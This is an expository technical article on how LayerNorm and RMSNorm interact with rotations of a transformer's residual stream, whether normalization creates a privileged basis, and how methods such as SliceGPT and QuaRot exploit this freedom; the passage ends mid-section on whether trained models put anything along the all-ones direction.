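# Rotation equivariance of LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and whether normalization gives transformers a privileged basis

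## What do normalization layers do, and what would make a basis privileged?

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm) rescale the vectors inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Most transformers apply one or the other before almost every computation, mainly to keep the numbers in a range where training stays stable. Both formulas refer to the individual entries of a vector, which raises the question of whether each entry means something on its own or the axes are arbitrary and any other set could replace them. The answer matters to people trying to work out what a trained model computes, because it determines whether it makes sense to ask what coordinate 17 represents. It also matters to engineers, because some methods for compressing a model start by rotating its internal vectors.

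### The residual stream and the pre-norm layout

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from 2025, $d$ is 2,880. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector for each token. Attention layers, which move information between positions, then alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

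Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has reading weights, the matrices that take input from the stream, and writing weights, the matrices whose output the layer adds back. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, a paper on training algorithms, sort the matrices of a standard transformer this way. The reading matrices are the query, key and value matrices of attention, the first matrix of each MLP, and the unembedding. The writing matrices are the embeddings, the output matrix of attention, and the last matrix of each MLP.

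In the pre-norm layout, a layer updates the stream $x$ like this:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + W_{\text{out}}\, f\big(W_{\text{in}}\, N(x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the normalization layer, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the reading and writing weights, and $f$ is the nonlinear part. (For attention, $f$ also takes in the normalized vectors at other positions.) The $x$ to the left of the plus sign has not gone through $N$, so normalization changes what a layer reads but not the stream itself, which can grow longer with depth. A final normalization comes just before the unembedding. Some models put normalization elsewhere, which can remove the freedom to rotate the stream, but pre-norm is the usual starting point.

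### The two formulas

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_i, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j,\quad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$, which is called centering, and then divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square (RMS). Each coordinate has a learned multiplier, the gain $g_i$, and a learned offset, the bias $b_i$. Software adds a small constant, epsilon, often around $10^{-5}$, to avoid dividing by zero.

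The vector $(1, 3, 3, 9)$ is a convenient example because its mean (4), standard deviation (3) and RMS (5) are whole numbers. The gains and bias below are arbitrary, and epsilon is zero.

| Step | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3, 3, 9) | (1, 3, 3, 9) |
| Centering | (−3, −1, −1, 5) | no such step |
| Division | (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.8) |
| Gains (1, 1, 2, 1) | (−1, −0.33, −0.67, 1.67) | (0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8) |
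| Bias (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.33, −0.67, 1.67) | no such step |

After the division, both vectors have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. RMSNorm's division keeps the entries in proportion, so the vector's direction doesn't change. LayerNorm's centering changes the vector's direction and flips the sign of its first entry. The gains then make two entries that started equal differ. An epsilon of $10^{-5}$ would change RMSNorm's divisor from 5 to 5.000001.

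Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because of its rescaling and could do without centering. Across several tasks they got comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time. In one translation test, 1,000 training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm, and translation quality barely differed. (They normalized the values that come out of a weight matrix. A pre-norm transformer normalizes the stream before the matrix, so the coordinates at issue are the stream's own.)

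RMSNorm has since become the default in open models. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Gemma and OLMo among the models that use it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plain pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that adds a gating step right after RMSNorm, partly to limit unusually large values in the residual stream.

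*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses "RMSNorm" for the division alone and treats any version with gains as a special case of LayerNorm. Gong and colleagues also write RMSNorm without gains. Both papers state that RMSNorm commutes with rotation, and readers who assume that RMSNorm includes gains will take this for a stronger claim than it is.

### Rotation, equivariance and invariance

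An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiplying by $Q$ preserves lengths and angles. Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but we call them all "rotations" for convenience. Multiplying the stream by $Q$ amounts to describing the same vectors with a different set of perpendicular axes.

A function $F$ is rotation-invariant if rotating the input doesn't change the output, meaning $F(Qx) = F(x)$ for every rotation $Q$. The length of a vector is one example. $F$ is rotation-equivariant if the output rotates with the input, meaning $F(Qx) = Q\,F(x)$ for every $Q$, as when $F$ doubles a vector. ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, is neither. It sends $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, but if a quarter turn first takes $(1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, ReLU returns $(1,1)$. An invariant function would have returned $(1,0)$ again, and an equivariant one would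 have returned $(0,1)$, which is $(1,0)$ after the same quarter turn.

Discussions of transformers use both "invariance" and "equivariance", often to describe the same fact at the level of the whole model and of its parts. If someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts all the weights to match, the model's predictions should stay the same. Ashkboos and colleagues call this invariance of the whole model "computational invariance". For it to hold with a single rotation throughout, each normalization layer must be equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way.

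### Two meanings of "privileged basis"

A basis is a choice of axes. It is privileged if the architecture or the training process treats those axes differently from arbitrary directions. Elhage et al. (2021) called a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its axes. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". I think their definition of a privileged basis combines two claims that are better kept separate.

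The first is about the architecture alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a thought experiment. If we apply a random invertible matrix $M$ to a model's word embeddings and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, we get an identical model with completely different coordinates, so nothing about the old coordinates can have been special. An activation function that acts on each entry separately would prevent this. The architecture then privileges the function's axes, regardless of what training does with them.

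The other claim is that a trained model's activations actually line up with the axes, which makes the basis privileged in practice. Elhage and colleagues warn that an architecturally privileged basis does not guarantee this alignment, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated features.

More surprisingly, activations can favor particular coordinates even when the architecture does not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer with one gain shared by all coordinates and no centering. They rotated its weights at random and the loss hardly changed, so the architecture had no preferred axes. Yet the trained activations were heavily concentrated on particular coordinates, the outlier coordinates that other researchers had reported in large models. The paper's title uses "privileged bases" for this concentration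 too, so a reader told that transformers "have a privileged basis" can easily conclude that the architecture is responsible, which was not the case in this experiment.

### A test for the architectural sense

The thought experiment with $M$ generalizes to a test of whether the same function can still be written with weights of the allowed form after a change of coordinates.

Suppose the new coordinates are $y = Qx$. Each writing matrix becomes $Q W_{\text{out}}$, so that what it adds arrives in the new coordinates. Each reading matrix becomes $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation. Both are ordinary matrices with no restriction on their entries, so they pass. The normalization layer has to become

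$$N'(y) = Q\,N(Q^\top y)$$

and here the test can fail. $N'$ always exists as a function, but it may not be a LayerNorm or an RMSNorm with any choice of gains and biases.

A model's symmetry group is the set of coordinate changes that leave its behavior unchanged. If the group includes every rotation, no axis is special. If it includes only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, the axes are privileged, because those changes always map axes to axes. In intermediate cases, one direction is special but the axes are not.

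In the thought experiment, $M$ could be any invertible matrix, but dividing by the RMS restricts it to rotations, optionally combined with rescaling every coordinate by the same factor. For example, $(1,3,3,9)$ and $(9,3,3,1)$ both have an RMS of 5, but doubling the last coordinate raises the first vector's RMS to about 9.3 and the second's to only about 5.1. The divisor changes by a different factor for each vector, so no fixed reading matrix can undo the change. Elhage and colleagues are setting normalization aside when they write that an arbitrary full-rank transformation of the stream would leave the function identical.

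Which rotations can be applied without changing the model's function also depends on how the gains must be stored. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains must stay in their own vector, with one number per coordinate, the only rotations allowed for an RMSNorm transformer are reorderings and sign flips, provided that no two coordinates share the same gains in every layer. If the gains may be multiplied into the neighbouring weights, all rotations are allowed. The function is the same in both cases, but the stored form matters to anyone who moves coordinate labels between models, because coordinate 17 in one saved model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same thing.

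### Residual-stream coordinates are not MLP neurons

The coordinates of an MLP's hidden vector can fairly be called neurons. The MLP's first matrix maps the residual stream to this vector, which is typically four times wider, and an activation function such as ReLU or a smoother variant then acts on each entry separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for various activation functions, which linear changes of coordinates before the function have the same effect as a linear change after it. For ReLU, these are reorderings combined with positive rescalings of each coordinate, while for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, they are only reorderings.

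They also tested whether this matters in practice, using a small image classifier. They transformed the weights feeding one of its ReLU layers, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered far more of its accuracy after a change compatible with ReLU than after a random rotation.

Another of their experiments shows how the two meanings relate in some vision models. In a standard ResNet-50, an image model that applies ReLU to its residual stream, rotating the coordinates reduced the share of units that a human could interpret. Rotation did not reduce this share in a modified ResNet-50 or another image model, neither of which applies an activation function to its residual stream. In these models, the architecture was a good guide to where interpretable axes would appear.

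A transformer's residual stream resembles the second group, because layers only add to it and no activation function acts on it directly. If anything in the forward pass singles out its coordinates, the most likely candidate is the normalization applied each time a layer reads from the stream.

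## Why does dividing by a vector's norm commute with rotation?

Rotating a vector changes its direction but not its length, so dividing by the length scales the vector by the same factor before or after the rotation. The order of the two operations therefore doesn't matter. Applying this two-line proof to every matrix in a transformer shows that you can rotate the residual stream throughout a trained model without changing the model's predictions.

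### The proof

Write $\|x\|$ for the length, or norm, of a vector, and let $n(x) = x/\|x\|$. If $R$ is orthogonal, then $R^\top R = I$, and

$$\|Rx\|^2 = (Rx)^\top(Rx) = x^\top R^\top R\,x = x^\top x = \|x\|^2$$

So $R$ preserves length, and therefore

$$n(Rx) = \frac{Rx}{\|Rx\|} = \frac{Rx}{\|x\|} = R\,n(x)$$

The vector $x = (3,4)$ has length 5, and a quarter turn sends $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$. Turning $x$ first gives $(-4,3)$, and dividing by 5 gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Dividing first gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and turning that also gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$.

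A quarter turn is an easy test because it maps the coordinate axes onto each other. Cubing each entry also commutes with it. A harder test is the rotation that sends $(a,b)$ to $\left(\frac{3a+4b}{5}, \frac{3b-4a}{5}\right)$, which moves the axes to new directions. It sends $(3,4)$ to $(5,0)$, and dividing by the norm then gives $(1,0)$. Dividing first gives $(0.6,0.8)$, which the rotation also sends to $(1,0)$. Cubing does not commute with this rotation, since rotating $(3,4)$ first gives $(125,0)$ and cubing first gives $(67.4,16.8)$.

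RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, so without gains its output is $\sqrt d\,n(x)$. The constant factor doesn't affect the proof. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) points out that epsilon doesn't affect it either. With epsilon, the divisor is $\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \epsilon}$, which still depends only on the length of $x$, so the equality stays exact.

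If we count reflections as rotations, the only functions that commute with every rotation are those that multiply $x$ by a number that depends only on its length. If $F$ is such a function, consider the reflection that keeps $x$ fixed and flips every direction perpendicular to it. Since $x$ doesn't change, $F(x)$ can't change either, so it has no perpendicular part and must be a multiple of $x$. The multiple is the same for all vectors of a given length, because some rotation takes any one of them to any other. So a step in a normalization layer can't be rotation-equivariant if it moves some vector off its own line, as LayerNorm's mean subtraction and unequal gains both do.

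### Stretching one axis breaks it

Dividing by the norm does not commute with the map $S$ that doubles the first coordinate. Stretching $(3,4)$ gives $(6,4)$, which has length 7.21, and dividing by that length gives $(0.83, 0.55)$. Dividing first gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and stretching that gives $(1.2, 0.8)$. The second result has length 1.44, whereas $n$ always produces vectors of length 1.

$n$ moves every vector to the nearest point of the unit sphere. A rotation maps the sphere onto itself, but a stretch turns it into an ellipsoid.

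### Rotating a whole transformer

Ashkboos and colleagues build this into a result about the entire network, Theorem 1 of *SliceGPT*. It applies to transformers whose normalization layers only divide by the norm. Choose any orthogonal matrix $Q$ and replace the weights as follows. (They write vectors as rows, so $Q$ and $Q^\top$ trade places in their version.)

| Weights | Replacement |
|---|---|
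| Embedding vector $e$ of each token | $Qe$ |
| Writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and its bias $b_{\text{out}}$ | $QW_{\text{out}}$ and $Qb_{\text{out}}$ |
| Reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ | $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ |
| Unembedding matrix $W_U$ | $W_UQ^\top$ |
| Biases added after a reading matrix or the unembedding | no change |

The new model computes exactly the same function as the old one. The proof follows the stream from start to finish. Right after the embedding, the new model holds $Qx$ wherever the old one held $x$. If that is true at the start of a block, then:

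1. Normalization gives $N(Qx) = Q\,N(x)$.
2. The reading matrix gives $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,N(x) = W_{\text{in}}N(x)$, the same numbers as in the old model.
3. The nonlinear part receives the same input and returns the same output.
4. The writing matrix produces the old result multiplied by $Q$. Call the old result $F(x)$.
5. The residual addition gives $Qx + QF(x) = Q\big(x + F(x)\big)$.

The next block therefore receives the old stream rotated by the same $Q$. After the last block, the unembedding cancels $Q$, so every next-token score is unchanged.

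One example is a tiny MLP block with a two-dimensional stream, two ReLU neurons, no biases, and plain division by the norm as its normalization. The example uses the harder rotation from the proof above.

| Step | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| After division by the norm | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Reading weights of neuron 1 | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| Reading weights of neuron 2 | (5, −5) | (−1, −7) |
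| Neurons before ReLU | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Neurons after ReLU | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Writing weights of neuron 1 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Output of the block | (6, 3) | (6, −3) |
| Stream after the addition | (9, 7) | (11, −3) |

Neuron 2 is off, so its writing weights don't matter. Applying the rotation to $(9,7)$ gives $(11,-3)$, as the theorem requires. The neurons have identical values in both models even though every vector in the stream is different. As Thrash and colleagues note, $Q$ doesn't have to commute with the nonlinearity, because the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity and the writing matrix restores it afterwards.

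The same reasoning applies to attention, provided that $Q$ is the same at every token position. The reading matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so these don't change, and neither do the attention weights. Rotary position embeddings, which current models usually use to encode word order, act on the queries and keys after they are computed, so the argument still holds.

The residual addition requires the whole network to share one rotation, because $Qx + Q'F(x)$ is a rotated copy of $x + F(x)$ only if $Q$ and $Q'$ are equal. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives the same constraint by letting each weight matrix have its own rotation and solving for the combinations that leave the output unchanged. Gong and colleagues describe the symmetry as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. Using a different rotation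 in each block requires an extra matrix in the skip connection, the path that carries $x$ around the block. SliceGPT does this, which adds a little computation.

### What normalization does single out

Without normalization, the residual stream would allow any invertible change of coordinates $y = Mx$, as in the thought experiment about word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues call this an "arbitrary full-rank linear transformation", ignoring normalization.

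With the norm included, a new reading matrix $W'$ receives $Mx/\|Mx\|$ and has to produce what the old one produced from $x/\|x\|$. Rearranging this requirement gives

$$W'Mx = \frac{\|Mx\|}{\|x\|}\,W_{\text{in}}x \quad\text{for every } x$$

The left side is linear in $x$. If $W_{\text{in}}$ doesn't discard any directions, the right side is linear only when the ratio $\|Mx\|/\|x\|$ is the same number $c$ for every $x$. Then $x^\top M^\top M x = c^2\,x^\top x$ for every $x$, so $M^\top M = c^2 I$, and $M$ is a rotation multiplied by $c$. If epsilon isn't zero, epsilon must also be multiplied by $c^2$.

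In a stream of width 1,280, this restriction reduces the degrees of freedom from 1,638,400 for an invertible matrix to 818,560 for a rotation, or $d(d-1)/2$. The rotations still form a continuous family, which includes rotations that take any chosen axis to any other direction. Dividing by the norm therefore can't make any particular coordinate special. As Sweeney also notes, any further restriction on an RMSNorm model comes from its gains.

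Dividing by the norm does fix length and angle. Consider the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. The invertible map that sends $(a,b)$ to $(a-b,b)$ makes them perpendicular. In a transformer with no normalization, that map would give an equally good description of the same model, so the angle between two directions in the residual stream would depend on the choice of coordinates. With normalization, every permitted change of coordinates preserves the angle. Researchers rely on this when they compare directions by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them.

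Some parts of a transformer allow any invertible change of coordinates, not just rotations. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) distinguishes coordinate changes in the residual stream from those inside an attention head. Within a head, no normalization or activation function acts on the coordinates between the value matrix and the output matrix, so one can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the head's output.

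François and Ravera also write that a full block, with its LayerNorm, biases and MLP activation functions, doesn't allow every change of coordinates in the residual stream. Of the three, only LayerNorm restricts which changes are allowed, because output biases can be transformed along with the matrices that write to the stream, and the activation functions act on the MLP's hidden coordinates.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, arrange a network's components by how much freedom each allows. Linear layers allow any invertible matrix, RMSNorm allows rotations, and GELU, a smooth activation function, allows only reorderings. They also point out that the matrix applied to the stream can be rectangular. The proof needs only $Q^\top Q = I$, and a tall matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 satisfies that, so the same argument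 can embed a model in a wider stream without changing its function. (The RMS divides by $d$, so the greater width introduces a constant factor that the reading weights have to absorb.)

Van Nierop counts how many parameters these symmetries make redundant. In GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters in van Nierop's table, 1,473,409 are redundant, or 1.3%. By van Nierop's formula, 293,761 of these come from rotations of the stream and the rest from changes of coordinates inside attention heads. The formula counts rotations in one dimension fewer than the stream has because GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean.

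### Rotating a trained model

The theorem holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Elhage and colleagues tested whether rounding matters by rotating their trained model, which had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280. The model's normalization scales every coordinate by the same gain, which commutes with rotation, so they could multiply a random orthogonal matrix into the weights.

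Before rotation, the model's test loss was about 3.02 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 20. Random rotations raised the loss by a tiny amount on average, much less than the variation from training the same model with different random starting weights. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model is "genuinely rotation-invariant", even when floating-point error is taken into account. They ran the test because Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that limited numerical precision makes some coordinates preferable to others. If the forward pass depended on those coordinates, rotating the weights should have raised the loss noticeably.

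Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream and the weights together, and the model kept working. Some forum posts nevertheless cite their paper for the opposite claim. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda writes that such a rotation should in principle preserve the function, but wrongly adds that this is "not the way trained models work". The paper's surprising finding was that certain activation coordinates had unusually large values. In a rotated copy of such a model, the large components no longer line up with the axes, but the predictions stay the same.

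I suspect part of the confusion comes from other operations that also involve rotation. Guda's own experiments rotate part of the stream while a model generates text and leave the weights unchanged. In one version, this changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. This result is consistent with the theorem, since nothing downstream undoes the rotation.

Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam, a standard training algorithm, trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so its path through training depends on the coordinates. Once training is finished, the model's weights determine the function it computes, regardless of how training reached them.

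Rotating the weights of an off-the-shelf model can still change the function it computes, because most such models have a separate gain for each coordinate. The gains, and the mean subtraction if the model uses LayerNorm, have to be folded into the neighbouring weights before the rotation. This rewriting is exact, and engineers do it routinely.

### What engineers use the freedom for

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses the theorem to remove outlier coordinates that interfere with quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A vector with one huge entry quantizes badly because the few available levels must span a range wide enough to include it, so the small entries lose detail.

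Their rotation is a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. It spreads a spike evenly over all the coordinates. With four coordinates, for example, it can turn $(8,0,0,0)$ into $(4,4,4,4)$, which has the same length and half the maximum. After absorbing the gains, they multiply the rotation into the weights ahead of time, so rotating the stream adds nothing to the running cost. (The method also rotates some vectors inside the attention and MLP blocks, and part of that work has to happen while the model runs.)

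With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 0.47. The model processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster.

SliceGPT uses the same freedom to make the stream narrower. Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms in the original coordinates, and perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. They then rotated the stream so that its coordinates lined up with the directions in which the activations vary most, and deleted the least important ones. Removing 25% of the coordinates this way raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B from 3.32 to only 4.60.

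The best axes for deletion also depend on what later layers do with each direction. Thrash and colleagues choose their rotation by combining the size of the activations with the sensitivity of the model's output. When they removed 30% of the residual stream's width from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 30.14 with their axes and to 57.17 with SliceGPT's.

Theus and colleagues use rotations to compare models trained from different random weights. Averaging the weights of two such models usually fails, partly because their coordinates don't correspond. Theus and colleagues look for a single rotation that aligns the two models' residual streams, and match the MLP neurons and attention heads separately. After this alignment, the loss stayed low along straight paths between the weights of independently trained GPT-2 models.

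## What does LayerNorm's mean subtraction do to the all-ones direction?

Dividing by the norm favors no direction, so any preference in LayerNorm must come from another step. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which removes the component along the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1 = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$ from every vector that a layer reads. To isolate this effect, this section leaves out LayerNorm's gains and bias except where it mentions them explicitly.

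### Centering is a projection

The mean of the entries of $x$ is $\mu = \mathbf 1^\top x/d$. Subtracting it from every entry amounts to subtracting the vector $\mu\mathbf 1$, so

$$x-\mu\mathbf 1 = Mx, \qquad M = I - \frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}$$

The matrix $M$ (no longer the invertible matrix of the earlier thought experiment) sends $\mathbf 1$ to zero and leaves a vector alone if its entries already sum to zero. Such vectors form a hyperplane, a flat space of $d-1$ dimensions perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, and $M$ drops every vector straight down onto it. The standard deviation is $\|Mx\|/\sqrt d$, which gives

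$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt d\,\frac{Mx}{\|Mx\|}$$

This is RMSNorm applied to $Mx$, which is how Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, write it.

The vector $x = (1,2,3)$ has mean 2, so $Mx = (-1,0,1)$, and LayerNorm returns $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. RMSNorm returns $(0.46, 0.93, 1.39)$. Both outputs have length $\sqrt3$, but only LayerNorm's entries sum to zero.

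The outputs of LayerNorm therefore lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ inside the hyperplane. In three dimensions this is a circle around the line through $(1,1,1)$. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) describes how epsilon, the gains and the bias change this shape. Epsilon moves every output inside the sphere, but at the usual $10^{-5}$ most points stay very close to the surface. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and tilt the hyperplane, and the bias shifts the result. If no gain is zero, the tilted hyperplane is perpendicular to $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$. With gains $(1,1,2)$, for example, the output above becomes $(-1.22, 0, 2.45)$, which is perpendicular to $(1, 1, 0.5)$. So the gains change which direction is missing from the output, but LayerNorm still removes the input's component along $\mathbf 1$.

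RMSNorm gives the same output for $x$ and for any positive multiple of $x$. LayerNorm also ignores any multiple of $\mathbf 1$ that we add, so $(1,2,3)$, $(10,20,30)$ and $(101,102,103)$ all have the same output. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, describe this geometrically: LayerNorm maps the entire plane containing $x$ and $\mathbf 1$ to two points, $\text{LayerNorm}(x)$ and its negative. (Multiples of $\mathbf 1$ are an exception, since nothing remains of them after centering.)

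### Layers can write to this direction but not read it

In a pre-norm transformer, LayerNorm centers only the copy of the residual stream that each layer takes as input. The stream itself keeps its component along $\mathbf 1$, and layers can add to it. But this component never affects the model's predictions, because every layer, as well as the unembedding, gets its input through a LayerNorm.

Some changes to the weights therefore have no effect. *Flat oceans* (2026) proves that adding any multiple of $\mathbf 1$ to each column of a matrix, and another to its bias, leaves the output of a LayerNorm directly after it unchanged. The same changes also have no effect when made to the weights that write to the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer, because the residual addition preserves the extra multiple of $\mathbf 1$ and the next LayerNorm removes it.

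Reading weights have a similar freedom: because LayerNorm's output is perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, we can add a multiple of $\mathbf 1$ to any row of the next matrix without changing that matrix's output. In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, Chun (2026) measures this effect with the local learning coefficient, a Bayesian measure of a model's effective number of parameters. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, the coefficient is $md/2$ after RMSNorm and $m(d-1)/2$ after LayerNorm. Chun proves this for a single linear layer with squared loss and conjectures it for deep networks. The reduction is only about 0.02% at $d = 4096$.

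Ni and colleagues also find that LayerNorm loses one dimension. They insert a normalization layer next to the activation function of a small MLP and ask how many extra hidden units the network needs to approximate its original function. Under suitable conditions, one extra unit is enough with RMSNorm. That unit holds a large constant, which makes the divisor nearly the same for every input. LayerNorm needs two because centering removes a dimension. They prove that neither number can be lower in the worst case.

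For interpretability, the loss of one direction rarely matters. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that if a model represents a feature as a fixed direction in the residual stream, LayerNorm turns it into another fixed direction, unless the original is parallel to $\mathbf 1$. A feature along a single coordinate axis loses only $1/d$ of its squared length to mean subtraction. After the subtraction, two coordinate axes have a cosine similarity of $-1/(d-1)$, which is $-0.5$ in three dimensions but only about $-0.0002$ at $d = 4096$.

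### Which rotations still commute

Suppose a rotation $Q$ sends $\mathbf 1$ to itself or to $-\mathbf 1$. Then $Q\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top Q^\top = \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which rearranges to $QM = MQ$. Since dividing by the norm commutes with every rotation,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(Qx) = \sqrt d\,\frac{MQx}{\|MQx\|} = \sqrt d\,\frac{QMx}{\|QMx\|} = Q\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)$$

No other rotation commutes with LayerNorm. If $\text{LayerNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)$ for every $x$, then $Q$ maps LayerNorm outputs to LayerNorm outputs. These outputs span the hyperplane, so $Q$ maps the hyperplane onto itself. Since rotations preserve right angles, $Q$ also maps the perpendicular line, which runs through $\mathbf 1$, onto itself. Rotations also preserve length, so $Q\mathbf 1$ must be $\mathbf 1$ or $-\mathbf 1$.

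The vector $Q\mathbf 1$ lists the row sums of $Q$, so the condition holds exactly when every row sums to 1 or every row sums to $-1$. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) derives this symmetry group in the same form, as the orthogonal matrices whose row and column sums are all equal.

Here are four changes of coordinates applied to $(1,2,3)$. The last is a 60-degree rotation around the line through $(1,1,1)$, whose matrix has rows $(2,-1,2)/3$, $(2,2,-1)/3$ and $(-1,2,2)/3$.

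| Change | Change first, then LayerNorm | LayerNorm first, then change |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of the first coordinate | (−1.37, 0.39, 0.98) | (1.22, 0, 1.22) |
| Flip every sign | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) |
| Swap the first two coordinates | (0, −1.22, 1.22) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) |
| Turn by 60 degrees | (0, −1.22, 1.22) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) |

LayerNorm doesn't commute with flipping the first sign, because the flip changes the mean from 2 to 4/3. With RMSNorm, flipping before or after normalizing gives $(-0.46, 0.93, 1.39)$, since squaring removes the sign. The turn and the swap have the same effect on $(1,2,3)$, but the turn sends the first axis to $(2,2,-1)/3$, which isn't a coordinate axis, and LayerNorm still commutes with the turn.

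Sweeney tested the sign flips on GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. Reordering the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match left the next-token scores unchanged except for rounding error. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates, again with matching weights, changed scores by as much as 105.8. GPT-2's gains can't explain this change, since a gain multiplies a coordinate by the same number whatever its sign, so centering must be responsible.

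If we choose perpendicular axes with the first along $\mathbf 1$, the permitted changes keep or reverse that axis and rotate the other $d-1$ dimensions in any way. For a stream of width 1,280, this reduces the rotational degrees of freedom from 818,560 to 817,281.

So LayerNorm without gains privileges one direction and no basis. Within the hyperplane, some permitted rotation takes any direction to any other, so none of them can be special. And $\mathbf 1$ itself doesn't distinguish between the coordinates, because it makes the same angle with every axis (89.1 degrees at $d=4096$). Riechers describes LayerNorm as defined relative to a "distinguished 'neural' basis", which is true of the formula but overstates how much of the basis the function depends on. As *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out, the mean and standard deviation depend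 on $x$ only through its inner products with $\mathbf 1$ and with itself:

$$\mu = \frac{\mathbf 1^\top x}{d}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{x^\top x}{d} - \mu^2$$

Anyone who knows where $\mathbf 1$ points can compute both without knowing the axes.

If $Q$ moves $\mathbf 1$ to a different direction, the rotated layer removes the component along $Q\mathbf 1$ and then divides by the norm. Standard LayerNorm code can't do this because it always removes the component along $\mathbf 1$, but engineers can avoid the problem by rewriting the weights so that nothing writes to the all-ones direction.

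### Do trained models put anything there?

Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, argue that centering is redundant because it has nothing to remove. They ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured the angle between $\mathbf 1$ and the vectors entering each normalization layer. A vector at 90 degrees to $\mathbf 1$ has no component along it, so centering leaves the vector unchanged.

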